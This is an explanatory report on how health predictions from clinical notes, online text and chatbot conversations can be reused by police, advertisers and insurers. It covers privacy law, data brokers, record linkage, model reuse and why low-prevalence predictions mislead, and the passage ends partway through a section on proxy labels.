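# Unintended Uses of Health Predictions: Incrimination of Patients, Personalised Advertising and Insurance Pricing

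## Health predictions and the purposes they are made for

A health prediction is a statement about a person's present or future health, usually a probability or score, that software derives from data. Hospitals use such predictions to decide which patients need attention first. Much of the source material is text, such as doctors' notes, discharge letters and transcripts of visits. Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) turns this text into usable data. *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans, 2017) describes the field's goal as developing computational methods to analyse free-text reports and extract knowledge from them.

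The same information is also useful outside medicine. Police may want it as evidence, advertisers may use it to decide whom to target, and insurers may use it to set prices. Some of these uses have already happened, often with only an ordinary medical file or a blood test. Others are so far only feared. An example introduces most of the terms needed to tell them apart.

### From a note to a decision

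Suppose a doctor sees a 29-year-old woman and types this into the clinic's system:

> Nine weeks pregnant by dates. Low mood since miscarriage last year, no thoughts of self-harm. Took a friend's oxycodone for back pain until March, none since. Smokes five a day. Mother had breast cancer at 41.

(The note is invented, and so are all the numbers attached to it below. Oxycodone is an opioid painkiller.)

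Software first finds the medical terms and links each to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so that "low mood" and "feeling down" are recorded as the same thing. The harder step is determining whether the doctor affirmed or denied each term, whether it refers to the present or the past, and whom it concerns.

| Words in the note | Extracted fact | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks pregnant | Pregnancy, current | Date lost, so the pregnancy looks current a year later |
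| Low mood since miscarriage last year | Depressive symptoms, current; miscarriage, past | Miscarriage attached to the present pregnancy |
| No thoughts of self-harm | Suicidal thoughts, denied | Denial dropped |
| Took a friend's oxycodone until March | Opioid use without prescription, past | Past use filed as current use |
| Smokes five a day | Tobacco use, current | Quantity lost |
| Mother had breast cancer at 41 | Breast cancer, mother | Cancer assigned to the patient |

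A second program takes these facts and estimates the probability that the woman will suffer depression in the year after the birth. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression, which adds a weight for each fact to a starting value and converts the sum *z* into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers fit the weights to the records of earlier patients whose outcomes they know. Suppose the starting value is −2.6 and the weights are 1.0 for current low mood, 0.3 for an earlier miscarriage, 0.3 for past opioid use and 0.2 for smoking. The sum is then −0.8 and the probability 0.31. A woman with none of these facts in her notes would have a probability of 0.07. If the probabilities are accurate, about 31 of every 100 women with our patient's probability will become depressed.

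The clinic's rule is that a midwife phones every woman who scores above 0.20. At a score of 0.31, more than two calls in three go to women who would have been fine. The clinic can accept this because a needless call takes ten minutes, while a missed depression can do much more harm. The cut-off is sensible only because the women above it get a phone call.

The note is a **record**, which is information that someone wrote down about a patient, like a test result or a prescription. The extracted facts and the 0.31 are **inferences**, which software derived and no clinician wrote. The program with its fitted weights is a **model**, which a company can copy and run on people who have never been to the clinic. A prosecutor who obtains the note has something the patient told her doctor, while one who obtains only the score has a guess about her future, which her past drug use raised from 0.25 to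 0.31. An insurer that buys the model can use it on other people without any of this patient's data.

Even the patient record is incomplete. Šuster and colleagues point out that clinicians write under time pressure and select what seems important to them, and that notes on stigmatised diseases may leave things out. They add that software's failure to find a condition in a text is not evidence that the patient does not have it.

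### Secondary use and purpose limitation

Secondary use is any use of health data for a purpose other than the care for which a clinic collected it. The midwife's phone call is primary use. Use of the woman's note is secondary when researchers pool it with a hundred thousand others to learn whether a drug harms the foetus in early pregnancy, or when an insurer searches it for reasons to charge her more.

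What separates these cases in law, where anything does, is purpose limitation: the rule that whoever collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, contains the best-known version. Where neither consent nor a specific law covers the new purpose, Article 6 lists what the holder of the data must weigh:

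- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the holder;
- the nature of the data, health data being among the most sensitive;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption, or codes in place of names.

The drug study does well on this list, since the researchers can work with coded notes and the woman suffers no consequence. The insurer does badly. She spoke in confidence to a doctor, about her health, and the consequence is a higher bill. The GDPR also gives research a head start, because Article 5 treats scientific and statistical reuse as compatible with the original purpose so long as safeguards are in place. (The European Health Data Space, a newer EU law, adds a formal channel for such reuse.)

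Research is favoured for good reasons. Large collections of patients' notes help researchers find the causes of diseases and the side effects of treatments, and for rare conditions no single hospital has enough patients to show a pattern. McGraw and Mandl (2021), in *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data*, tie this to the "learning healthcare system", an idea long promoted by the US National Academy of Medicine, in which ordinary care keeps producing evidence that improves later care. Asking every patient for consent can also make results less accurate. Šuster and colleagues note that people who agree differ from those who do not, so a study limited to volunteers can reach the wrong conclusions. Research also differs from uses that target individuals, since a drug-safety study produces a finding about a drug, and nobody opens a patient's file to make a decision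 about that patient.

The public is more willing to allow research than commercial exploitation, according to Šuster and colleagues, who want the rules to treat the two differently. O'Doherty, Christofides and colleagues (2016), in *If you build it, they will come*, report that support also varies with the country, the type of sample and who gets access. Research can also cause controversy, as it did in Denmark, where a general-practice database reused patients' diagnoses for research over several years without the patients or their doctors knowing. Even when names are removed, a finding can harm a group whose members nobody has identified.

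The type of data also does not determine whether a prediction is used to help or harm people. McGraw and Mandl give the example of home ownership and employment, which predict whether people take their medicines as prescribed. A health service could use that prediction to offer help to those likely to struggle, but a company could use it to penalise them.

### Whom the privacy rules bind

The main health privacy law in the United States is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers and other health plans, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. Their contractors, called "business associates", must also follow parts of the rules. A covered provider generally needs a patient's written permission to give her information to her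 employer, sell it or use it for advertising, but the rule has exceptions, including some for police.

HIPAA does not apply to anyone else. HHS lists life insurers, employers, workers' compensation carriers, most schools, many child protection agencies and most law enforcement agencies among the organisations that need not comply. The police and the life insurer, two of the three groups with an obvious interest in our patient's note, therefore have no HIPAA duties once they hold it.

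According to McGraw and Mandl, HIPAA's coverage depends on who holds the data, whatever type of data it is. A patient's postcode or income falls under HIPAA when a hospital uses it in connection with her care, while a diagnosis she types into a period-tracking app usually does not. According to HHS, the rules do not protect internet search history, location data or information that people voluntarily share online, and in most cases they do not protect what people enter into apps for personal use. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, says the same of personal health records that no covered provider or plan offers. When a patient moves her file from a hospital's system into an app she chooses, oversight passes from HHS to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in general and has no comparably detailed health privacy rules.

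About a quarter of Americans have turned to a chatbot for medical advice, according to Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* Users in the United States can also connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, explains in the Harvard Law Today article that HIPAA does not typically govern these services, and that a record loses much of its federal protection when it leaves the hospital system. *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen, 2026) includes discrimination among the risks of uploading a whole record. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* lists protections that still apply, including the Federal Trade Commission's powers and state statutes such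 as Washington's My Health My Data Act, so a user's protection depends a good deal on where she lives.

European law starts from the type of data. Article 9 of the GDPR places "data concerning health" in a special category and prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The definition covers any personal data that reveal information about someone's health status, which can include an app's data and, on a natural reading, an inference like the 0.31. The regulation also defines "profiling" as the automated evaluation of a person and names health among the things a profile may predict. It does not apply to criminal investigations by the police. The text may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules. Lexie White reported in *EU member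 states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they intend to keep the present definition of personal data.

### Early warnings

Researchers in clinical NLP raised the possibility of misuse fairly early, though briefly. Šuster and colleagues gave it one paragraph under the heading "dual use", meaning that the same tool can help or harm. They worried that linking clinical notes to social media accounts, which other researchers were already attempting in order to improve documentation, could expose sensitive details about a person whose online identity is known. They also worried that NLP tools could be used on clinical notes to determine people's "insurability and employability". In the terms used here, the first is a reuse of records and the second produces new inferences from them. They cited no case of either misuse.

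Their main argument, however, was that strict access rules had held back a field that could do patients a lot of good. They proposed, among other remedies, that institutions share trained models as a less sensitive substitute for notes, because nobody could reconstruct the original text from them. Cohen is less sure of that protection and warns of prompts that would let someone identify an individual within a data set. Even if the protection holds, it covers only the patients whose notes went into the model, not the people on whom its next owner runs it.

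O'Doherty and colleagues had discussed the subject much more fully the year before, covering biobanks, clinical records, consumer genetic tests, social media and fitness trackers. They described uses that had already occurred, including criminal investigations, paternity disputes and the identification of disaster victims, as well as hypothetical ones, mainly rationing health care according to how responsibly people appear to live.

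One documented case followed the killing of the Swedish foreign minister, Anna Lindh, in 2003. Police asked the national newborn-screening biobank for the suspect's DNA. The biobank keeps blood samples that health services collect from babies to test for rare diseases. It provided the DNA without any court involvement, the DNA was compared with traces from the crime scene, and the suspect was convicted. Police reused a stored sample, which is closest to a record, and the case involved no language processing or health prediction.

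The conviction is hard to regret, but O'Doherty and colleagues object to how it was obtained, because any consent given for the samples did not cover criminal investigation. When Sweden used newborn samples again, to identify victims of the December 2004 tsunami, it first passed a temporary amendment to the law. That decision also had critics, but people accountable to the public had made it.

They argue more broadly that consent, ethics review and the removal of names protect individual research subjects, but were not designed to stop a government or company from using a whole collection for a new purpose. The worst precedent they cite is the Dutch population register, which officials had set up partly for social research. From 1941 it was used to find Jews for deportation, and 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The historical study they rely on attributes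 the gap largely to the register. They do not predict that this will happen again, and their examples show only that collections are sometimes put to such uses, not how often.

### What police, advertisers and insurers want to know

Police mostly want to know whether a person did something in the past and whether a prosecutor can prove it. In our patient's note, they would be interested in the line about her friend's oxycodone and, where abortion is a crime, the words "nine weeks pregnant" if a later visit finds no pregnancy. The depression score would be nearly worthless as proof. Records serve this purpose best, and a chatbot's logs may be as useful as a clinic's files. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that litigants or government agencies could potentially obtain health information shared with ChatGPT by subpoena or court order. Police sometimes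 also want to know whether someone will be dangerous, and then a prediction becomes attractive.

Advertisers want to know who is likely to buy something, and when. A woman who is nine weeks pregnant, for example, is likely to buy a pram in about half a year. Advertisers can infer the pregnancy from searches and purchases, without her name or a doctor's note. These inferences are accurate enough because an advertisement can be profitable even if the prediction is wrong for most of the people who see it, as long as enough of the others buy. HIPAA does not cover most of the companies that hold this kind of data.

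An insurer wants to predict how much a person will cost over the life of the policy, compared with the price. Smoking matters to a life insurer, and so may the low mood and the mother's early cancer, where the law allows their use. The insurer can tolerate errors about individuals if its estimates are accurate on average across thousands of policies, though the individuals bear the consequences of those errors. McGraw and Mandl worry about a cruder practice, in which companies use income, housing and similar data to avoid insuring the groups at highest risk. An insurer would not need anyone's medical record to do this.

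## How records, inferences and models reach new users

An outsider can learn about our patient's health in three main ways: by buying records that she or her clinic made, by inferring her condition from her posts and chats, or by running a model that a hospital trained on other people's data. Police can also force a clinic to hand over her file. These routes use different data and fail in different ways.

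### Selling and linking records

Data brokers are companies that collect personal information and resell or share it. Much of what they sell did not come from clinics. In the United States, someone who searches online for health insurance often lands on a "lead generation" site, which asks for personal details in return for quotes and sells the answers to insurance agents. In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) filled in the forms on 105 of these sites under invented identities and signed up as buyers on three platforms that trade this information.

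They bought nearly 400 records for about $1,100. None of the platforms asked them to prove that they ran a real business or checked how they planned to use the data. The records had fields for name, phone number, date of birth, height, weight and income. Some platforms also had fields for pregnancy, smoking, prescriptions or medical conditions, and one let buyers exclude people by condition or pregnancy, which is useful to insurance sellers. The medical-conditions field was empty in all 304 records from the two platforms that had one. The purchase shows that almost anyone can buy these records, but not how often buyers get a diagnosis.

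Some exchanges auction the records. Bidders first see part of a record, such as a location and a health condition, and the winner gets the person's name and phone number. On 59 of the sites, a company that certifies consent collected contact details and health answers as visitors typed them, so visitors who changed their minds and closed the page had already shared this information.

A record becomes more valuable when a broker links it to another file. Two files about the same people rarely share an ID number, so the broker compares fields that both contain. Email addresses and phone numbers are the obvious choice. If those are missing, date of birth, sex and postcode together will often single out one person, although none does so alone. Statisticians call such fields quasi-identifiers. For example, a broker could use them to link answers from an insurance form to a supermarket's loyalty-card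 file.

| Insurance form | Health answer | Loyalty-card file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, born 14 March 1997, ZIP 97201 | Pregnant | Card 0417: woman, 14 March 1997, 97201 | One match; her shopping and her pregnancy now sit in one profile |
| Man, born 2 February 1960, ZIP 97209 | Diabetes | Cards 2230 and 5518: both men, 2 February 1960, 97209 | Two matches; the broker drops the record, guesses, or marks both men as diabetic |
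| Woman, born 30 September 1988, ZIP 97214 | Depression | Card 7702: woman, 3 September 1988, 97214 | No exact match, because someone mistyped the date |

The broker could match the mistyped record by accepting dates that nearly agree, but that rule would also link some records that belong to different people. Brokers also match files to phones, using the advertising identifier that each phone's operating system assigns. Two companies can link their separate profiles of a web user by matching cookies, which *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes as routine.

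Vendors link records to the wrong person's device more often than their own figures suggest. They advertise their match rate, the share of a customer's records that they can tie to some device, but this does not measure whether the device belongs to the right person. In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) checked links that two leading vendors made between American voter files and phones in 2019 and 2020. A polling company with which both researchers were associated had ordered the links and also surveyed people on those phones, so the researchers could compare the age and gender that each phone's user reported with those of the linked voter.

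Age bracket and gender both agreed in 21.8% of one vendor's links between phones and voters, and in 23.6% of the links that the other vendor labelled as matches to an individual. Some wrong links will agree by chance. If correct links always agree and wrong ones agree 10% of the time, the share of correct links, *q*, satisfies q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.236, so q is about 0.15, or 0.13 for the first vendor. These products are several years old, and the 21.8% rests on only 119 links. But the vendor with the 23.6% figure tied each matched phone to about eight voters on average, as one would expect if it was matching households. If the voter file had included health data, a daughter's pregnancy could have been linked to her father's phone.

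An advertiser can tolerate links this poor. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025) describes a hypothetical insurer that raises the premiums of everyone it finds in an HIV database. But if that insurer relied on such links, it would mostly raise the wrong people's premiums.

Some of the data are made up. About 80% of the records that Vekaria and colleagues bought from one platform, QuoteWizard, gave the same height and weight, 65 inches and 175 pounds, although its form asks for neither. They also bought back the record of a test identity they had created, and it gave the same values, though they had made this person five inches taller and ten pounds lighter. The false values raised the person's body mass index from 24, which is normal, to 29, which is nearly obese. They warn that an insurer could use such values to estimate a premium.

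### Inferring health from ordinary text

A company with no record of a person's health can still label her using a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. To train one, the company needs examples that somebody has already sorted. One well-known set comes from eRisk, a contest in detecting mental illness from online text. It contains Reddit messages from 135 users who had mentioned being diagnosed with depression and from 752 other users picked at random.

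Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018) trained classifiers on this set in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*. For the simplest kind, software turns each user's messages into numbers, such as how often the user writes "I", which earlier researchers had found more often in essays by depressed students. Training then sets a weight for each number, much as in the clinic's depression program, until the output separates the two groups as well as possible. The classifier can then estimate the probability of depression from anyone's messages, including those of people who have never seen a doctor. The same procedure would work on search queries.

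The meaning of the probability depends on the labels. Nobody checked the Reddit users' diagnoses, and some of the 752 others may well have been depressed. The dataset's makers had also picked the comparison users from people who had posted recently, so the date of a user's last message helped reveal which group the user was in. Trotzek and colleagues showed that a model given only that date scored 0.78 out of 1 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of depressed users a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. They discarded the dates and told the organisers. A buyer who saw only that score would have thought the model could detect depression.

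Labelling posts does not take much work. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, labelled 1,400 Reddit posts by hand and trained a classifier that then sorted 11,981. It was 92% accurate on labelled posts they had held back. The classifier sorted posts by whether they raised worries about medical AI, but sorting them by the writers' health would take the same work.

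Large language models remove even that step, because anyone can ask one whether the writer of a text seems depressed. The answers are mediocre until someone trains the model further. In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, a general model sorted social-media posts by mental health condition with 58.7% accuracy and missed a third of the posts labelled as suicidal. Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on labelled examples, raised its accuracy to 88.6%, and a specialised model reached 91.9%. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 97% across the depression studies collected in *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, so a buyer can learn little from a single figure without knowing which text and labels it was based on.

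The better results tend to come from text that people wrote or spoke for an assessment, which an advertiser or insurer would rarely have. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* reports 0.70 to 0.75 for detecting depression from patients' written descriptions of themselves by prompting alone, and 0.84 with a classifier trained on a language model's numerical summary of the text. In *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, eight fine-tuned models reached 0.83 to 0.89 against clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.79 for a standard questionnaire, though not every model's lead was statistically significant.

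Predictions from private messages, which are closer to what a platform holds, are much less accurate. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) used the Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, who had also filled in eight questionnaires about their online lives. Ten language models predicted the questionnaire answers from the previous month's messages. With the better of two search methods, predictions correlated with the adolescents' own answers at 0.38 for how often they discussed mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for hostile treatment by peers. For the other five questionnaires, which included sleep disturbance and felt support, correlations lay between −0.23 and 0.06. The highest correlation, 0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people.

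Ding and colleagues also explain how a useless model can look good. On the questionnaire about belonging, the predictions differed from the true scores by an average of about a quarter of the scale. But when the researchers divided the scale into four bands, the models put only 24% to 32% of the adolescents in the right one. The models had mostly given everybody similar, middling scores. Part of the difficulty is that the archive contains a friend's kind message but not whether the recipient felt supported by it. None of the eight questionnaires is a diagnosis, so the study does not show how well a model would detect depression itself. It does show that more text does not solve the problem, since the adolescents' full archives came to 2.4 million messages.

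Conversations with chatbots reveal more, because people discuss their health in them. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about their troubles, with instructions to keep personal details private. A separate model then tried to reconstruct 21 facts from each chat. It could recover between 33% and 41% of a profile, and where it made a guess, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. In 239 of the 240 chats, it could infer at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Longer chats and chats with more distressed characters did not reveal noticeably more.

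These numbers come from a simulation in which the simulated patient had access to the full profile and every conversation was about mental health. Wang and colleagues compared the chats with real counselling transcripts and found about as much disclosure in both, which makes the simulation more credible, but a chat about recipes would presumably reveal far less. The experiment does establish a difference between disclosure, which is what a user chooses to tell, and exposure, which is what software can infer from it and the user cannot control.

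Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, had a model classify 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health data in 21.31% of them. They also examined ChatGPT's memory, the notes that the service keeps about a user between conversations. Over 95% of the notes appeared without the user having asked for one, judging by whether the preceding message contained a phrase such as "remember this". The notes tended to record temporary symptoms as lasting traits. Someone who asks about a week of bad sleep could therefore end up with a lasting note that they have insomnia, and a later reader would have no way of knowing that ChatGPT inferred this and no doctor diagnosed it.

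### Reusing a trained model

A company that obtains the clinic's depression program can put it to a new use with very little work.

The easiest thing to change is the cut-off, which the clinic set at 0.20. Suppose an insurer keeps the model's weights but refuses cover to anyone who scores above 0.10. A smoker who once had a miscarriage and has no symptoms scores 0.11, so the insurer would refuse her cover, although the clinic would not have phoned her.

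The new owner of a neural network can also replace its last layer. The earlier layers turn a text *x* into a list of numbers that summarise it, and the last layer turns that list into an answer, such as the probability of depression. The owner keeps the early layers, *E*, attaches a new final classifier, *C*, and trains the combination C(E(x)) on a small set of examples of whatever it wants to predict. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) showed that this can beat a model trained from scratch on the same small set, because the early layers retain what they learned from the original data. The paper also points out that nobody can ask patients to consent to everything a trained model could predict, because nobody can list it all in advance, and that erasing the original training data does not prevent this reuse, because the new owner does not need them.

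A new user can repurpose a language model by changing a single sentence in its prompt. A hospital might ask the model to "List the problems that need follow-up", and an insurer might ask it to "List anything that would make this person expensive to insure".

Selling models is also legally easier than selling data. According to *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), companies that could not trade personal data under data protection law were increasingly trading or renting out models trained on it.

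A model may predict poorly when it is reused for a new purpose. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used surveys of 2,121 American families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, including the teenager's health. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the easiest ones the best model was typically little better than a very simple one. This is indirect evidence about reuse, because they trained a new model for each outcome and used survey answers rather than clinical notes, and a hospital's far larger data set might give better predictions. But it counts against the idea that a rich data set can predict any outcome its owner chooses. A poor model can do as much harm as a good one if the buyer does not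 test it.

### People who were never in the data

Anonymising patient records does little to protect the applicants an insurer might score with the model, though hospitals usually cite it in response to worries about reuse. In the clinic's program, the weight of 1.0 for low mood came from earlier patients' records and would be the same with or without their names. New applicants supply their own data, so the insurer doesn't need to know who the earlier patients were.

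*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes an imagined case in which psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer recordings of their voices, and researchers use them to train a model that detects depression or anxiety from speech. The researchers anonymise everything properly and then sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on recordings of applicants who phone its hotline. European data protection law does not stop the sale, because an anonymous model is not personal data. The law does apply once the insurer scores an applicant, but the insurer can ask for her consent, and she may not get a policy if she refuses.

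The hospital could also give the insurer the anonymised recordings to train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a documented case of records being reused, in which UK Biobank, a large British research collection, shared anonymised data with insurance companies. Reuse of the voice model remains a feared possibility.

Letting patients withdraw their data does not protect applicants either. If one volunteer in a hundred thousand asks for her data back, the model's weights will hardly change, and an applicant who calls the hotline will get the same score. Mühlhoff argued in *AI models*, an interview with heise online, that consent is the wrong tool because each volunteer in effect decides for everybody. He calls the interest at stake "predictive privacy", which a company can violate by predicting something about a person that she never told anyone.

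Harm to people whose data were not used to build a model is not enough by itself to condemn it. Volunteers in old studies helped to establish that smoking kills, and insurers charge smokers more, but hardly anyone thinks the studies should have been kept secret. An insurance applicant, however, knows that she smokes, knows that the insurer is asking, and can dispute a wrong answer. A score computed from her voice may reveal something she did not mean to tell, or be wrong without her ever finding out.

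### Should researchers withhold models?

A team that has trained a clinical model can keep it inside the hospital, let outsiders query it through a website or programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues set out these options in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (2026).

Publishing models can help patients. Šuster and colleagues attribute the slow progress of clinical NLP partly to a lack of shared models, and suggest that researchers combine models from several hospitals when they cannot pool the notes. Publication also lets outsiders look for errors, which is valuable because many models are trained on the unrepresentative patients of a single hospital. Hospitals can protect privacy by running open-weight models on their own machines. Ding and colleagues used only downloadable models so that the adolescents'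 messages would never leave their secure system, and Zaman and Hoque did the same with the donated chats.

Withholding a model may also achieve little, because a company can get a rough depression score without a hospital's help by collecting Reddit posts or prompting a general model. The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared the model would be used for fake propaganda. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) recounts that OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse in that time and then published the largest version, while critics suspected that the caution was meant to create hype.

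GPT-2 is a weak guide to medical models, though. Propaganda has to appear in public to work, whereas an insurer can score applicants for years without anybody outside noticing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that the misuse may come long after release, for instance when another company takes over the one that built the model. And publication cannot be undone. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that downloadable weights let people modify a model and pass it on outside the arrangements under which a hospital first shared it, while a developer who only answers queries can limit them, log them and cut a user off. (Their main worry is that models leak fragments of patients' data, but the point holds for reuse too.)

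The risk of publishing a model depends largely on how much it adds to what an outsider could build anyway. In the figures above, prompting reaches an AUROC of about 0.7 for depression and a trained classifier reaches 0.84, so a good clinical model would be useful to an outsider, and clinics hold the labelled data needed to train one. The risk also depends on the model's input. Advertisers don't have discharge letters, so a model that works only on those is of little use to them, whereas a model that detects depression from a voice works on any phone call. It seems reasonable to publish the discharge-letter model fairly freely and to make people apply for access to the voice model, especially where the condition carries a stigma.

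OpenAI chose to review the risks of releasing GPT-2, but Leins and colleagues doubt that every laboratory has the resources for such a review, or that a scholarly association should act as gatekeeper. They raise the possibility of requiring a structured risk assessment with every model release, and a plan for managing any risk it finds. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would go further and restrict a model to the purpose for which researchers collected its data. Hospitals could then share a model built for care with each other, but not with an insurer. Developers would also have to register riskier models with a public authority. The restriction on purpose would be hard to enforce. The insurer in their example could make the model that detects depression from voice part of a larger scoring system, where the suspected depression would affect the price but never appear in any file.

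## Why predictions made for care mislead when used for other purposes

A health prediction model can work as its developers intended and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. When a clinic uses a depression model to decide which patients to phone, these errors lead to unnecessary calls, but an insurer or police force using the same model could charge people more or investigate them because of the same errors.

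### Most flagged people may not have the condition

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Neither figure tells a flagged woman how likely she is to have the condition. For that she needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really have it. It depends on *p*, the share of the whole group that has the condition:

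PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of the group that the model flags rightly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly.

Suppose a company runs a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on 100,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the condition. The model flags 400 of the 500 people who have it. It also flags 5% of the other 99,500, which is 4,975 people. Only 400 of the 5,375 flagged people, or about 7%, have the condition.

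| Share affected | People affected | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 40 | 4,998 | 0.8% |

The model is the same in all three rows, but it might be quite useful in a specialist clinic, where one patient in twenty has the condition, and nearly useless when a company runs it on all its customers.

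At 0.5%, the model flags about 12 unaffected people for every affected one. Acting on the list does more good than harm only if the benefit to one affected person is more than 12 times the harm to one unaffected person. A supportive phone call can meet that test. If each call takes ten minutes, a clinic spends a little over two hours for each affected person it reaches, and each unaffected person loses ten minutes.

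If the condition were illegal drug use and the police arrested everyone on the list, they would arrest 12 innocent people for each guilty one. No benefit from arresting the guilty person could justify that. Even searching or interviewing everyone on the list would seriously burden 4,975 innocent people.

Insurers have a better argument than the police for using the list, because they need to be right only on average. People on the list are about 15 times as likely to be ill as the average person, so charging each of them for the group's average risk would cover the group's total costs. But 93 in every 100 would pay extra for an illness they do not have, and a surcharge that treated everyone on the list as ill would collect too much in total.

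The share of people flagged by a suicide prediction model who go on to have the predicted outcome, its positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common that outcome is in the group being assessed. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study design, and PPV was between 6% and 17%. They also calculated the PPV of a slightly better model in different groups, assuming that it flagged people who went on to harm themselves ten times as often as people who did not. Among patients discharged after treatment for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and the model's PPV for repeat self-harm would be 66%. Its PPV for suicide would be 17% in the same group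 and 0.1% in the general population.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate even for deciding which patients get treatment. They recommend instead that everyone treated for self-harm receive an assessment and follow-up care. This inaccuracy casts doubt on some uses of the scores in care, and much more on punitive uses.

Published figures often look better because of how researchers chose the people they studied. One study in the review had a PPV of 90%, but its 600 children came from emergency departments and nearly half had harmed themselves. If only 1.5% had done so, the review's figure for the general population, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 14%. This may also partly explain why another review, described in *Methods and interventions to predict and tackle suicide risk* (2024), found an average PPV of 41%.

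Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can mislead even more. The best model in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (2026) was 96% accurate, but it found only 30% of the adolescents who had attempted suicide, and only 27% of those it flagged had done so. Those figures imply that about 2.7% of the group had attempted suicide, so a program that flagged nobody would have been about 97% accurate.

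Even a model that ranks people very well can be wrong about most of those it ranks highest. Maisog, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants*, predicted which members of US health plans would cost more than $250,000 in the next year. Only 0.16% of members cost that much. Their model had an excellent AUROC of 0.91, yet they expected only 199 of the 500 highest-ranked people to cost that much. They designed it for care management, in which a health professional reviews each case and might offer a phone call or a referral to a specialist. For that purpose 199 in 500 is a good result, and they estimated net savings of $7.3 million a year. A company that used the same list to avoid insuring people could expect to turn away 301 who would not have cost that much.

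Software that reads notes has the same problem. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find stigmatising words about addiction. Its F1 score, averaged over notes with and without such words, was 0.978 on a test set in which half the notes contained them. The average fell to 0.759 on all 288,130 notes from the same hospital system, of which only 0.72% contained them. The score for notes without such words must have stayed close to 1, so the score for notes with them was a little above 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to false positives from hospital drug tests, which the next section covers.

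### A model predicts its label

A model learns to predict whatever outcome its developers recorded for earlier patients, called the label. The label is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and this is probably true of the clinic's depression program. If its developers took the outcomes from medical records, the score of 0.31 is the chance that a doctor will *diagnose* depression, and women who never mentioned their symptoms count as healthy.

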